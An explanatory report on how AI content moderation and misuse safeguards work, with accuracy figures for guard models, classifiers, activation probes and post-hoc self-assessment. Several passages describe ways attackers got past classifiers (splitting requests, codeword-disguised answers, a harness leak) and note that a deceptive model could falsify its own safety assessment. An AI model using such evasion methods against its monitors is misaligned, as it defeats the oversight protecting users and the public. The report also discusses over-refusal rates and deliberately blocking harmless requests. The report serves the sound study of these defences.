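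Although the model writes words, a developer can still get a score from it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for the previous version, explains that the probability of the first token can serve as the score for "unsafe". If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3 and "safe" nearly all the rest, it will normally write "safe", but a cautious developer with a threshold of 0.2 can still block the message.

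ShieldGemma uses a similar method but checks one rule at a time. Its prompt contains a single policy, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the text violates it. The answer must start with "Yes" or "No", and a formula turns the probabilities of those two tokens into a score:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + *α*) / (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + exp(LL(No)/*T*) + 2*α*)

LL is the logarithm of a token's probability. The developer can raise *T* above 1 or *α* above 0 to pull scores toward 0.5. Google used *T* = 1 and *α* = 0 in its tests, which reduces the formula to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Setting *α* to 0.1 would lower it to 0.7.

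A developer runs six prompts to check a text for all six of ShieldGemma's harm types. Google took the highest score as the overall result. Each prompt also asks the model to explain its answer step by step, but the explanation comes after "Yes" or "No", so it cannot change the score.

Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose rules apply. To create training examples for it, the Qwen team trained a strict model and a lenient one on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, then labeled texts as controversial when the two models disagreed. An application for children can treat "controversial" as unsafe, while a forum for novelists can treat it as safe. This is simpler than choosing a numerical threshold, but it offers only two settings.

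The Qwen team also made a streaming version, which classifies a reply token by token so an application can stop the reply partway through. Both versions come in three sizes and cover 119 languages and dialects. Llama Guard 4 is optimised for English text, and Meta leaves testing in other languages to developers.

These models are still used, although newer ones keep appearing. The October paper *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tests the largest streaming version of Qwen3Guard. Google's later *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images.

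### Models that follow a developer's own policy

Llama Guard lets developers rewrite its category descriptions, but Meta trained it on a particular taxonomy, and its judgements may partly reflect that training. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model in two sizes that it trained to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. The developer puts the policy in the system message, which holds the model's instructions, and the text to classify in the user message. The model reasons through the policy before giving its verdict, so its reasoning, unlike ShieldGemma's explanation, can affect the result.

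OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four sections: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the rule, and short borderline examples. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which leave the exceptions unclear. Policies of about 400 to 600 tokens seem to work best, though the model can handle around 10,000. The developer also chooses the form of the verdict, which can be a 0 or 1, a category label, or a label with a short reason and the numbers of the rules that apply.

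This makes policies quick and cheap to change. If a forum decides to allow swearing but ban insults to other members, its staff can rewrite a paragraph instead of labelling thousands of new examples and retraining a classifier. They can also run both policies on the same posts to see which decisions change.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes the method's drawbacks. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate. Reasoning also takes time and computing power, so OpenAI runs smaller, faster classifiers first and sends only selected content to its internal version. In one test, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if every label matched. The larger version got 46.3% right, compared with 52.2% for the internal version. This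 scoring is strict, but OpenAI also found that each added policy slightly reduced accuracy.

OpenAI's guide says that asking for reasons often catches subtleties that a simple label misses. Tests of other guard models show less benefit. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) introduced a guard model from the chip company NVIDIA that has a built-in taxonomy, accepts custom policies and can run with or without reasoning. They found that reasoning helped people inspect decisions but did not consistently improve accuracy. *AprielGuard* reports nearly identical overall results with and without reasoning. Written reasons may therefore be more useful for reviewing decisions and appeals than for improving accuracy. They also need checking, because OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy it was given.

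Some newer models accept a written policy but return a score directly. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a test of one such model, the small Shieldstral, using a policy based on the social network Bluesky's. The researchers asked the model ten questions about each post, one for each harm label, and included the full policy with each question. If every score was below 0.5, the post counted as safe. Otherwise it got the label with the highest score.

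*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that return a choice or a probability without writing text. Jev was competitive with specialised systems on five benchmarks, and generally did better when the researchers showed it similar cases that moderators had already decided. Earlier decisions can settle points that a written rule leaves open. But Jev's confidence was not consistently calibrated, and Laya's was less useful for spotting errors.

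Open models also let a developer download a version and keep it, which avoids the unannounced changes Jigsaw made to Perspective. But the definition of harm now depends partly on the prompt, so a developer who rewrites a policy without saving the old one also changes the measurement without leaving a record. Hartmann and colleagues warn that developers track prompt versions no more carefully than companies tracked models.

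### Which taxonomies cover false or misleading content?

There is no standard list of harms. Llama Guard 4 uses categories based on a taxonomy from MLCommons, a non-profit industry consortium. Developers of other models have adapted research datasets or written their own lists. The lists differ most on false content. *ProGuard* (2025), a guard model paper, gives one of the broadest definitions. Its "False Information" category includes fabricated news, manipulated media and false claims presented as facts.

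| System | What the taxonomy covers | Any category for false or misleading content? |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Toxicity and five narrower attributes | No |
| omni-moderation | Thirteen categories of harassment, hate, wrongdoing, self-harm, sexual content and violence | No |
| ShieldGemma | Six harm types: sexual content, hate, dangerous content, harassment, violence and profanity | No, though harassment includes denying tragic events |
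| Llama Guard 4 | Fourteen categories, including crimes, privacy, specialised advice and weapons | Partly: defamation and incorrect information about elections |
| Qwen3Guard | Nine categories, including violence, illegal acts, personal data and copyright | Partly: false information about government actions, historical events or public figures |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Thirteen core categories and a set of narrower ones | Yes, including deception and manipulation |
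| AprielGuard | Sixteen categories, including toxicity, privacy, fraud and security threats | Yes, including misinformation, fake news and "unverified, misleading information" |
| ProGuard | A broad list that includes sexual crimes and graphic content | Yes: false information |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Nothing built in | Only if the developer's policy has one |

The partial entries are narrow. Llama Guard's defamation category applies only to statements about a real, living person that are "verifiably false" and likely to harm their reputation. Its elections category covers errors about how, when and where to vote. An invented statistic about a medicine fits neither category. It might fall under specialised advice, but that category covers medical advice whether it is right or wrong. Qwen3Guard puts false political information under "Politically Sensitive Topics", a name that could also describe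 accurate text, so a developer needs to read the definition to know what the category covers.

A developer can fill such gaps by writing a policy, but how well it works depends on whether a model can recognise the problem from the text's wording. OpenAI's sample policy on spam treats "Guaranteed 10,000 new followers overnight!" as a misleading claim, which a model can recognise from the promise itself. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting classifiers to new policies, includes a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard that prohibits investment advice that claims certainty and medical advice that lacks a disclaimer. A model can check for both without knowing any finance or medicine, but wrong medical advice that ends with "ask your doctor" might satisfy the rule.

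To enforce a general rule against false statements, the model would need to know the facts. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard without web access on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions with short answers. The larger version answered 14.2% of them correctly and 82.2% incorrectly.

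## How do providers screen conversations with their own models?

A company that runs its own language model can screen the model's activations as well as the text. Anthropic and Google have each published detailed accounts of safeguards that do both. These safeguards target a few severe harms, mainly help with weapons and cyberattacks, rather than harmful content in general.

### A written list becomes training data

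Anthropic designed its first Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main concern was universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that defeat a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, who developed the classifiers, argue that a person without expertise would need many detailed and correct answers to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on nearly every question is much more dangerous than one that works once.

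The starting point is a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, it permits topics such as school chemistry and common medications, and forbids topics such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted topics limit over-refusal by giving the classifiers examples of harmless chemistry.

Anthropic turns the list into training data in four steps:

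1. A model without safety training writes questions that cover the categories on the list.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each question, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software varies the examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
4. A model invents further jailbreaks from descriptions of existing ones.

The researchers also add harmless material from contractors. If a new threat appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real ones.

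They used this data to train the input and output classifiers. The output classifier receives only the answer, and after every token it updates a score that predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. The answer stops as soon as the score passes the threshold.

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

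The prototype refused too many requests for everyday use, so Anthropic trained an improved version. In automated tests, this version blocked more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty programme still found one universal jailbreak against this version.

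### Why context matters

In further tests, attackers got past the input classifier by splitting up their requests, and past the output classifier by having the model disguise its answers.

Suppose a user and a model agree to call a garage "the jar" and its lock "the lid". The model then writes, "Press on the left side of the lid until the jar opens." A classifier that sees only this sentence will probably treat it as kitchen advice, but one that also sees the agreement has the information it needs to recognise a burglary tip. These classifiers don't cover burglary, but the same principle applies to the harms they do cover.

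The exchange classifier replaces both the input and output classifiers. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the prompt and the answer so far after each new batch of tokens. This also helps catch harmful requests that are split into pieces, because the model often combines the pieces when it begins to answer.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they defined as attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, a rate less than half as high. These counts are small, however, and at the older design's rate testers would have found only about four in 226,000 attempts.

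Disguising a model's answers also makes them less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. On a test of advanced science questions, one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between the two results worries the researchers because it suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy even less.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce this cost, Anthropic built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because its flags trigger a second check, not a refusal.

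In Anthropic's cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Suppose the small one costs 1 unit per exchange and the large one costs 3. For 1,000 exchanges:

- The large classifier alone costs 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 units.
- The cascade costs 1,000 × 1 + 100 × 3 = 1,300 units.

The cascade uses less than half as much compute. The first stage accounts for 1,000 of the 1,300 units, or 77%, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Total compute fell 5.4-fold from the earlier exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from an updated large classifier and better engineering.

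Most of the remaining cost was therefore in the first stage, and reducing it further required a cheaper way to screen everything.

### Probes on the model's activations

A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed to write the answer. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

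The basic probe has a simple formula:

*p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ), where *z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers at token *t*. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight from *W*, then adds the results and a constant *b* to get a raw score *z*ₜ. The function σ converts this score into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95, and −3 becomes about 0.05.

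A single odd token can produce a very high score in a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore average the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens:

average score = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token scores 10 and the fifteen before it score −4 each. Without smoothing, the score of 10 would give a probability of harm of nearly 100%. The average of all sixteen scores is (10 − 60) / 16 = −3.1, or a probability of about 4%, so the answer continues. The deployed probe instead uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

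Training is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two answers might begin with the same paragraph of ordinary chemistry before one of them becomes dangerous. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give the harmless shared paragraph a 0.5 probability of harm. The researchers instead weight each position by the exponential of its average score, so positions that look harmless count for little. The probe is then barely penalized for scoring the opening paragraph as harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless answer still carries a heavy penalty, because in practice a single flag stops everything that follows.

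On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak tests, the probe did nearly as well as the larger classifier. It also tended to make different mistakes, so combining the two worked better than using either alone. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a reason not to let it refuse requests by itself.

In the final system, the probe screens everything and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system combines the raw scores:

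final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe scores an exchange at 2 and the classifier scores it at −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of 44%. That is below a threshold of 50%, so the answer would continue.

If the probe uses almost no compute, screening the 1,000 exchanges in the example takes about 55 × 3 = 165 units instead of 1,300. This is about an eight-fold reduction, which matches the researchers' figure.

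### What the new version gained

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

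The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell from 0.38% of requests in the 2025 version to 0.05%. The second figure comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. The new design doesn't explain the whole drop, because the older design refused only 0.073% when the researchers rebuilt it for this comparison. The cascade without a probe refused fewer requests than the final system. These rates are averages over all users, most of whom probably never ask about dangerous chemicals or germs, so a chemist or biologist may get far more false alarms.

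The security result is encouraging but rests on few discovered vulnerabilities. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the exchange classifier's rate, they would have found about two, so the test can't show that the final system is safer than the exchange classifier. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

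### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The experiments cover only prompts, not answers. Cyberattack requests are hard to classify because they can look much like requests to defend a system, and both can look like ordinary programming.

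The main technical problem was long prompts. Training on them is expensive, so the researchers wanted probes that learned from short prompts and still worked on long ones. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so it can miss a short harmful passage. If ten tokens in a 10,000-token document score 5 and the rest score −2, the average is −1.99, almost the same as for a harmless document.

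One of Google's solutions averages the token scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. In the example, the window that covers the harmful passage scores 5, however long the document is. (The actual probe uses a weighted average.) Another design, MultiMax, has several sets of weights and adds up the highest token score from each.

Google's cascade passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends it to a language model only if the score falls in between. Anthropic's final system instead sends every exchange that the probe flags to a second classifier.

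Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty was large. A cascade could also beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error rate weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, so a company more worried about misses might rank the systems differently.

Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini. But the new designs did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and the researchers cite work arguing that stopping such attackers may be impossible. Anthropic has suggested that probes are hard to fool because internal activations are difficult to manipulate, but Google's result is a reason to treat that claim with caution.

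### Sending the request to a weaker model

Providers can send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), these were certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using one model's output to train another. The reasoning is that Opus 4.8 can answer with less risk because it can't complete the most dangerous tasks.

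When a flagged request switches automatically to a weaker model, the user sees a message that the weaker model is responding, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic lets users turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

This makes false alarms less disruptive, because a programmer with an innocent question still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The company can therefore set a lower threshold for flagging requests. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they affected fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests for the earlier system, because a session can contain many requests and the Fable classifiers cover more subjects.

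For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw in code | Allow |

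Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It accepts more false alarms to miss fewer harmful requests, a choice that has drawn complaints such as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. A small group of security professionals and infrastructure providers can use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these safeguards removed.

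### Reviewing conversations afterwards

Some safeguards let the model answer and check for misuse afterward. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

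The user doesn't see this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation. Claude doesn't have to reread the conversation because the results of processing it are still in the computer's memory. The exchange therefore adds less than 2% to the computing required, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method.

Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't reflect harms that both systems miss. Such shared misses are a real possibility because Claude learned to make these assessments from examples written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

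Even a 1% false-alarm rate can create a lot of unnecessary work. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful (an invented figure), self-assessment would flag 780 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore need the priority scores to decide what to read first.

The method works better with larger models. At the same false-alarm rate, the smallest of four models tested caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. The method also seems to detect harms it wasn't trained on. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, it detected the missing type almost as well as before.

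Self-assessment worked poorly as an instant block, reducing the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%. According to ifeng.com (凤凰网), attackers who see a block can work out what caused it and try again. Later review gives them no such feedback. Every night, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team. The system found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

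The method is less reliable for monitoring the model's own misconduct, since a model that deceives the user could also give a false assessment.

Later review also requires records, which some business customers don't allow Anthropic to keep. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a test version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for these customers. The service looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

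A setting meant for internal use at Anthropic turned off both the blocking and the logging of the company's bioweapon classifiers for about 50,000 contract workers, who generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that without those logs, nobody could find the flagged traffic later without going back to the raw transcripts.

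### How narrow are these safeguards?

The strongest results come from classifiers that cover a very narrow subject. Anthropic tested a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons and reported that it detected 94.8% of them with no false alarms. The test used synthetic conversations, which may be easier to classify than real ones. The task is also unusually well defined, because few people need weapon designs and the forbidden information is fairly specific.

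A provider's classifiers can cover only part of a subject. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover cheating in games, general cryptocurrency theft, or fraud and scams that involve no malware or other hacking. Separate classifiers cover some of these activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful.

Investigations after the fact cover more kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes influence operations, surveillance of dissidents and a network of fake dating apps, as well as cyberattacks and weapons. The company chose these cases as notable, so they don't show what share of such misuse it finds. They also concern people running an operation, who leave a pattern across many conversations that a single misleading article would not.

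## How is accuracy measured, and how accurate are these systems?

Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy by running it on texts already labeled harmful or harmless and comparing its outputs with the labels. The same classifier can look excellent or nearly useless depending on which errors the researchers count and what share of the texts is harmful.

### Counting errors

Suppose a test contains 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages. A classifier flags 450 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones, so it misses 50 harmful messages and raises 5 false alarms.

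| Measure | What it means | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful messages that the classifier flags | 450 / 500 = 90% |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful messages that it lets through | 50 / 500 = 10% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless messages that it flags | 5 / 500 = 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are harmful | 450 / 455 = 98.9% |
| Accuracy | Share of all messages that it gets right | 945 / 1,000 = 94.5% |
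| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 2 × 0.989 × 0.9 / 1.889 = 0.94 |

F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays low if either one is low. A classifier with perfect precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.55.

### Why rare harm lowers precision

Now suppose the same classifier screens a million real messages, of which 0.1% are harmful. It catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 900 / (900 + 9,990), or about 8%, so moderators have to read about twelve flagged messages to find a harmful one.

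The general formula, with *p* as the share of messages that are harmful, is:

precision = *p* × recall / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate)

The problem doesn't show up on a balanced benchmark, which has one harmless message for each harmful one, while the traffic in this example has 999. Plain accuracy is even more misleading. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on the million messages, while the classifier is 99.0% accurate.

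Researchers still have good reasons to balance their tests. A random sample of this traffic would contain about one harmful message per thousand, so labelling enough messages to find a useful number of harmful ones would take a very long time. A test with only harmful texts would be worse. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) points out that a model could get full marks on such a test by flagging everything.

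When harm is this rare, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching the last few harmful messages. Perfect recall would raise precision in the example to only about 9%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deepfake fraud, shows that in a case with the same recall and share of harm, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision to 47.4%.

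Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, applied this reasoning to Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. In detecting English messages that try to trick people into giving up money or access, the service had 92.5% recall and a 4.3% false-alarm rate. Its precision was 95.7% on the balanced test. If 1% of real messages were harmful, precision would be about 18% at the same rates. Tuzhykov's cautious estimate, which allows for the small test size, is 8.3%.

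The service raised no false alarms for romance scams, but the test had only about 120 harmless English messages in that category, too few to show that the true false-alarm rate is zero. The rate could plausibly be as high as 3.2%. In that case, if 1% of messages were harmful, precision could be as low as 20%.

### Measures that cover every threshold

Recall and precision depend on the threshold. Two other measures summarise how well a classifier ranks texts, whatever threshold a developer chooses.

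AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.95, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful text scores higher in four of the six pairs, so AUROC is 4 / 6 = 0.67.

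AUPRC summarises precision and recall instead. A common way to estimate it is to go down the list from the highest score, note the precision at each harmful text, and average these values. In the example, the two harmful texts are second and third on the list, which gives precisions of 1/2 and 2/3 and an average of 0.58.

If each harmless text appeared ten times, AUROC would still be 0.67, but AUPRC would fall to 0.13. AUROC is therefore easier to compare between datasets, but a developer can't tell from it whether most flags are wrong. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites earlier work on this difference between the two measures.

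Ranking messages accurately by risk also doesn't guarantee a good threshold. In Tuzhykov's English test of messages about gambling harm, the service's risk scores had a perfect AUROC of 1, yet its recommended actions missed 14.4% of harmful messages.

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from how often it is right. The usual version groups decisions by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. Suppose a model makes 100 decisions with 95% confidence and gets 80 right, a gap of 0.15. It makes another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right, a gap of 0.05. The calibration error is (0.15 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10.

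### The labels are judgements too

All these measures treat the labels as correct, but people often disagree about which label is right. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026), five people with research backgrounds in language processing labelled 200 texts under three rules. Pairs of labellers agreed on average 70% of the time about whether sensitive wording was prominent enough to break a rule, 71% about whether the author had a harmful intention, and 83% about whether the text gave practical instructions for harm. The researchers deliberately chose many difficult texts, so agreement on ordinary messages is probably higher.

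Labels also depend on the policy behind them. In *Iris Content Guard*, a paper on the company Reflection's own classifier, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) had two language models check the labels of public benchmarks against Reflection's policy. Both models flagged the original label as conflicting with the policy for about 16% of items. Those labels aren't necessarily mistakes, since one service may ban swearing that another allows. But a classifier that applied Reflection's policy perfectly would still be scored as wrong on those items.

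### OpenAI's figures for its endpoint

In June 2026, OpenAI published AUPRC figures for all thirteen categories of its moderation model. OpenAI had measured them on text from public data when it released the model in September 2024.

| Type of harm | Broad category | Narrower categories |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 | Involving minors: 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic: 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent: 0.826; instructions: 0.673 |
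| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening: 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening: 0.711 |
| Advice on wrongdoing | 0.747 | Violent: 0.725 |

Every narrower category has a lower AUPRC than the broad one. Threats may be harder to recognise than insults, but they are also rarer, and rarity alone lowers AUPRC. OpenAI doesn't report the share of harmful texts in each category, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to rarity.

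To know how many threats the endpoint catches and how many harmless posts it flags, a developer needs its recall and false-alarm rate at a particular threshold. The 0.637 for threatening harassment is neither of these, so it doesn't mean that the endpoint catches 64% of threats. OpenAI's document doesn't report either measure, or any accuracy figures for images.

Accuracy can be very low on harms that a tool was not built to find. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating specialised subjects, tested several tools on harmful questions about finance, medicine and law. OpenAI's moderation tool and Perspective both had an F1 below 0.01, while WildGuard, an open guard model, reached 0.84.

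### Guard models and general models on the same texts

Hu's *Safety-Flag* compares models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven public benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. The comparison below leaves out one benchmark about everyday morality, which guard models aren't meant to cover. The six general-purpose models are open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

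| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma rarely flagged harmless texts, but Llama Guard 3 missed a third of the harmful ones and ShieldGemma missed half. Some of the harms ShieldGemma missed were outside its policy. WildGuard and Aegis missed fewer harmful texts, but each was trained on data that overlapped with one of the benchmarks, which may have improved its results.

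The average for general models combines some that flag too much with others that miss too much. Across all seven benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless texts, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer commercial model, was more balanced. It flagged 9.7% of harmless texts and missed 19.4% of harmful ones.

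All six general models were overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects much of this by dividing the log-odds of each verdict by a fixed number. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best number was about 9. If the model gives a text a 99.9% chance of being harmful, the log-odds are about 6.9. Dividing by 9 gives 0.77, or a 68% chance.

The correction cut the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But 68% is still above 50%, so the model still flags the same texts, and Llama's false alarms remain. OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors even before the correction, although it missed more than half of the harmful texts.

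A model's confidence can also help decide which texts to send to human reviewers. When Hu set aside the half of the texts on which each model was least confident, the error rate for Google's Gemma 2 fell from 17.3% on all texts to 8.4% on the rest. OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because it was confident in many of its wrong answers.

Which model is best depends on the service. Hu compares them with a simple cost formula:

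cost = (1 − *π*) × false-alarm rate + *π* × *λ* × miss rate

Here *π* is the share of texts that are harmful, and *λ* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 5% of texts are harmful and both errors are equally bad, OLMo's weighted error is 0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05 × 0.541 = 0.12, compared with 0.18 for Qwen2.5 32B, which had the best F1. If a miss is ten times worse, OLMo's weighted error rises to 0.36 and Qwen's only to 0.22.

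### Do models apply the rule they are given?

A model can be good at separating harmful texts from harmless ones and still be poor at identifying which rule a text breaks. Zhang, Peng and Loftin tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models on four moderation datasets. On OpenAI's public dataset, with all types of harm merged into one, GPT-5.2 had a recall of 0.97 and Gemini 0.95. Recall for individual categories was sometimes far lower:

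- GPT-5.2 reached 0.35 for graphic violence.
- Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.37 for violence.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.38 for harassment.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini probably detected that many of these texts were harmful but didn't assign them to the right category. This mistake matters little to a service that blocks all harmful content, but it matters a lot to one that sends threats to the police and insults to a volunteer moderator.

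The researchers then gave the models three separate rules, which prohibited prominent sensitive wording, harmful intention and practical instructions for harm. Existing datasets don't have labels for each rule, so GPT-4.1 scored every text on six features, such as how strongly the author supports what the text describes. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. In the check on 200 texts, these labels matched the majority of human annotators in 82% of cases for the wording rule, 84% for the intention rule and 98% for the instructions rule.

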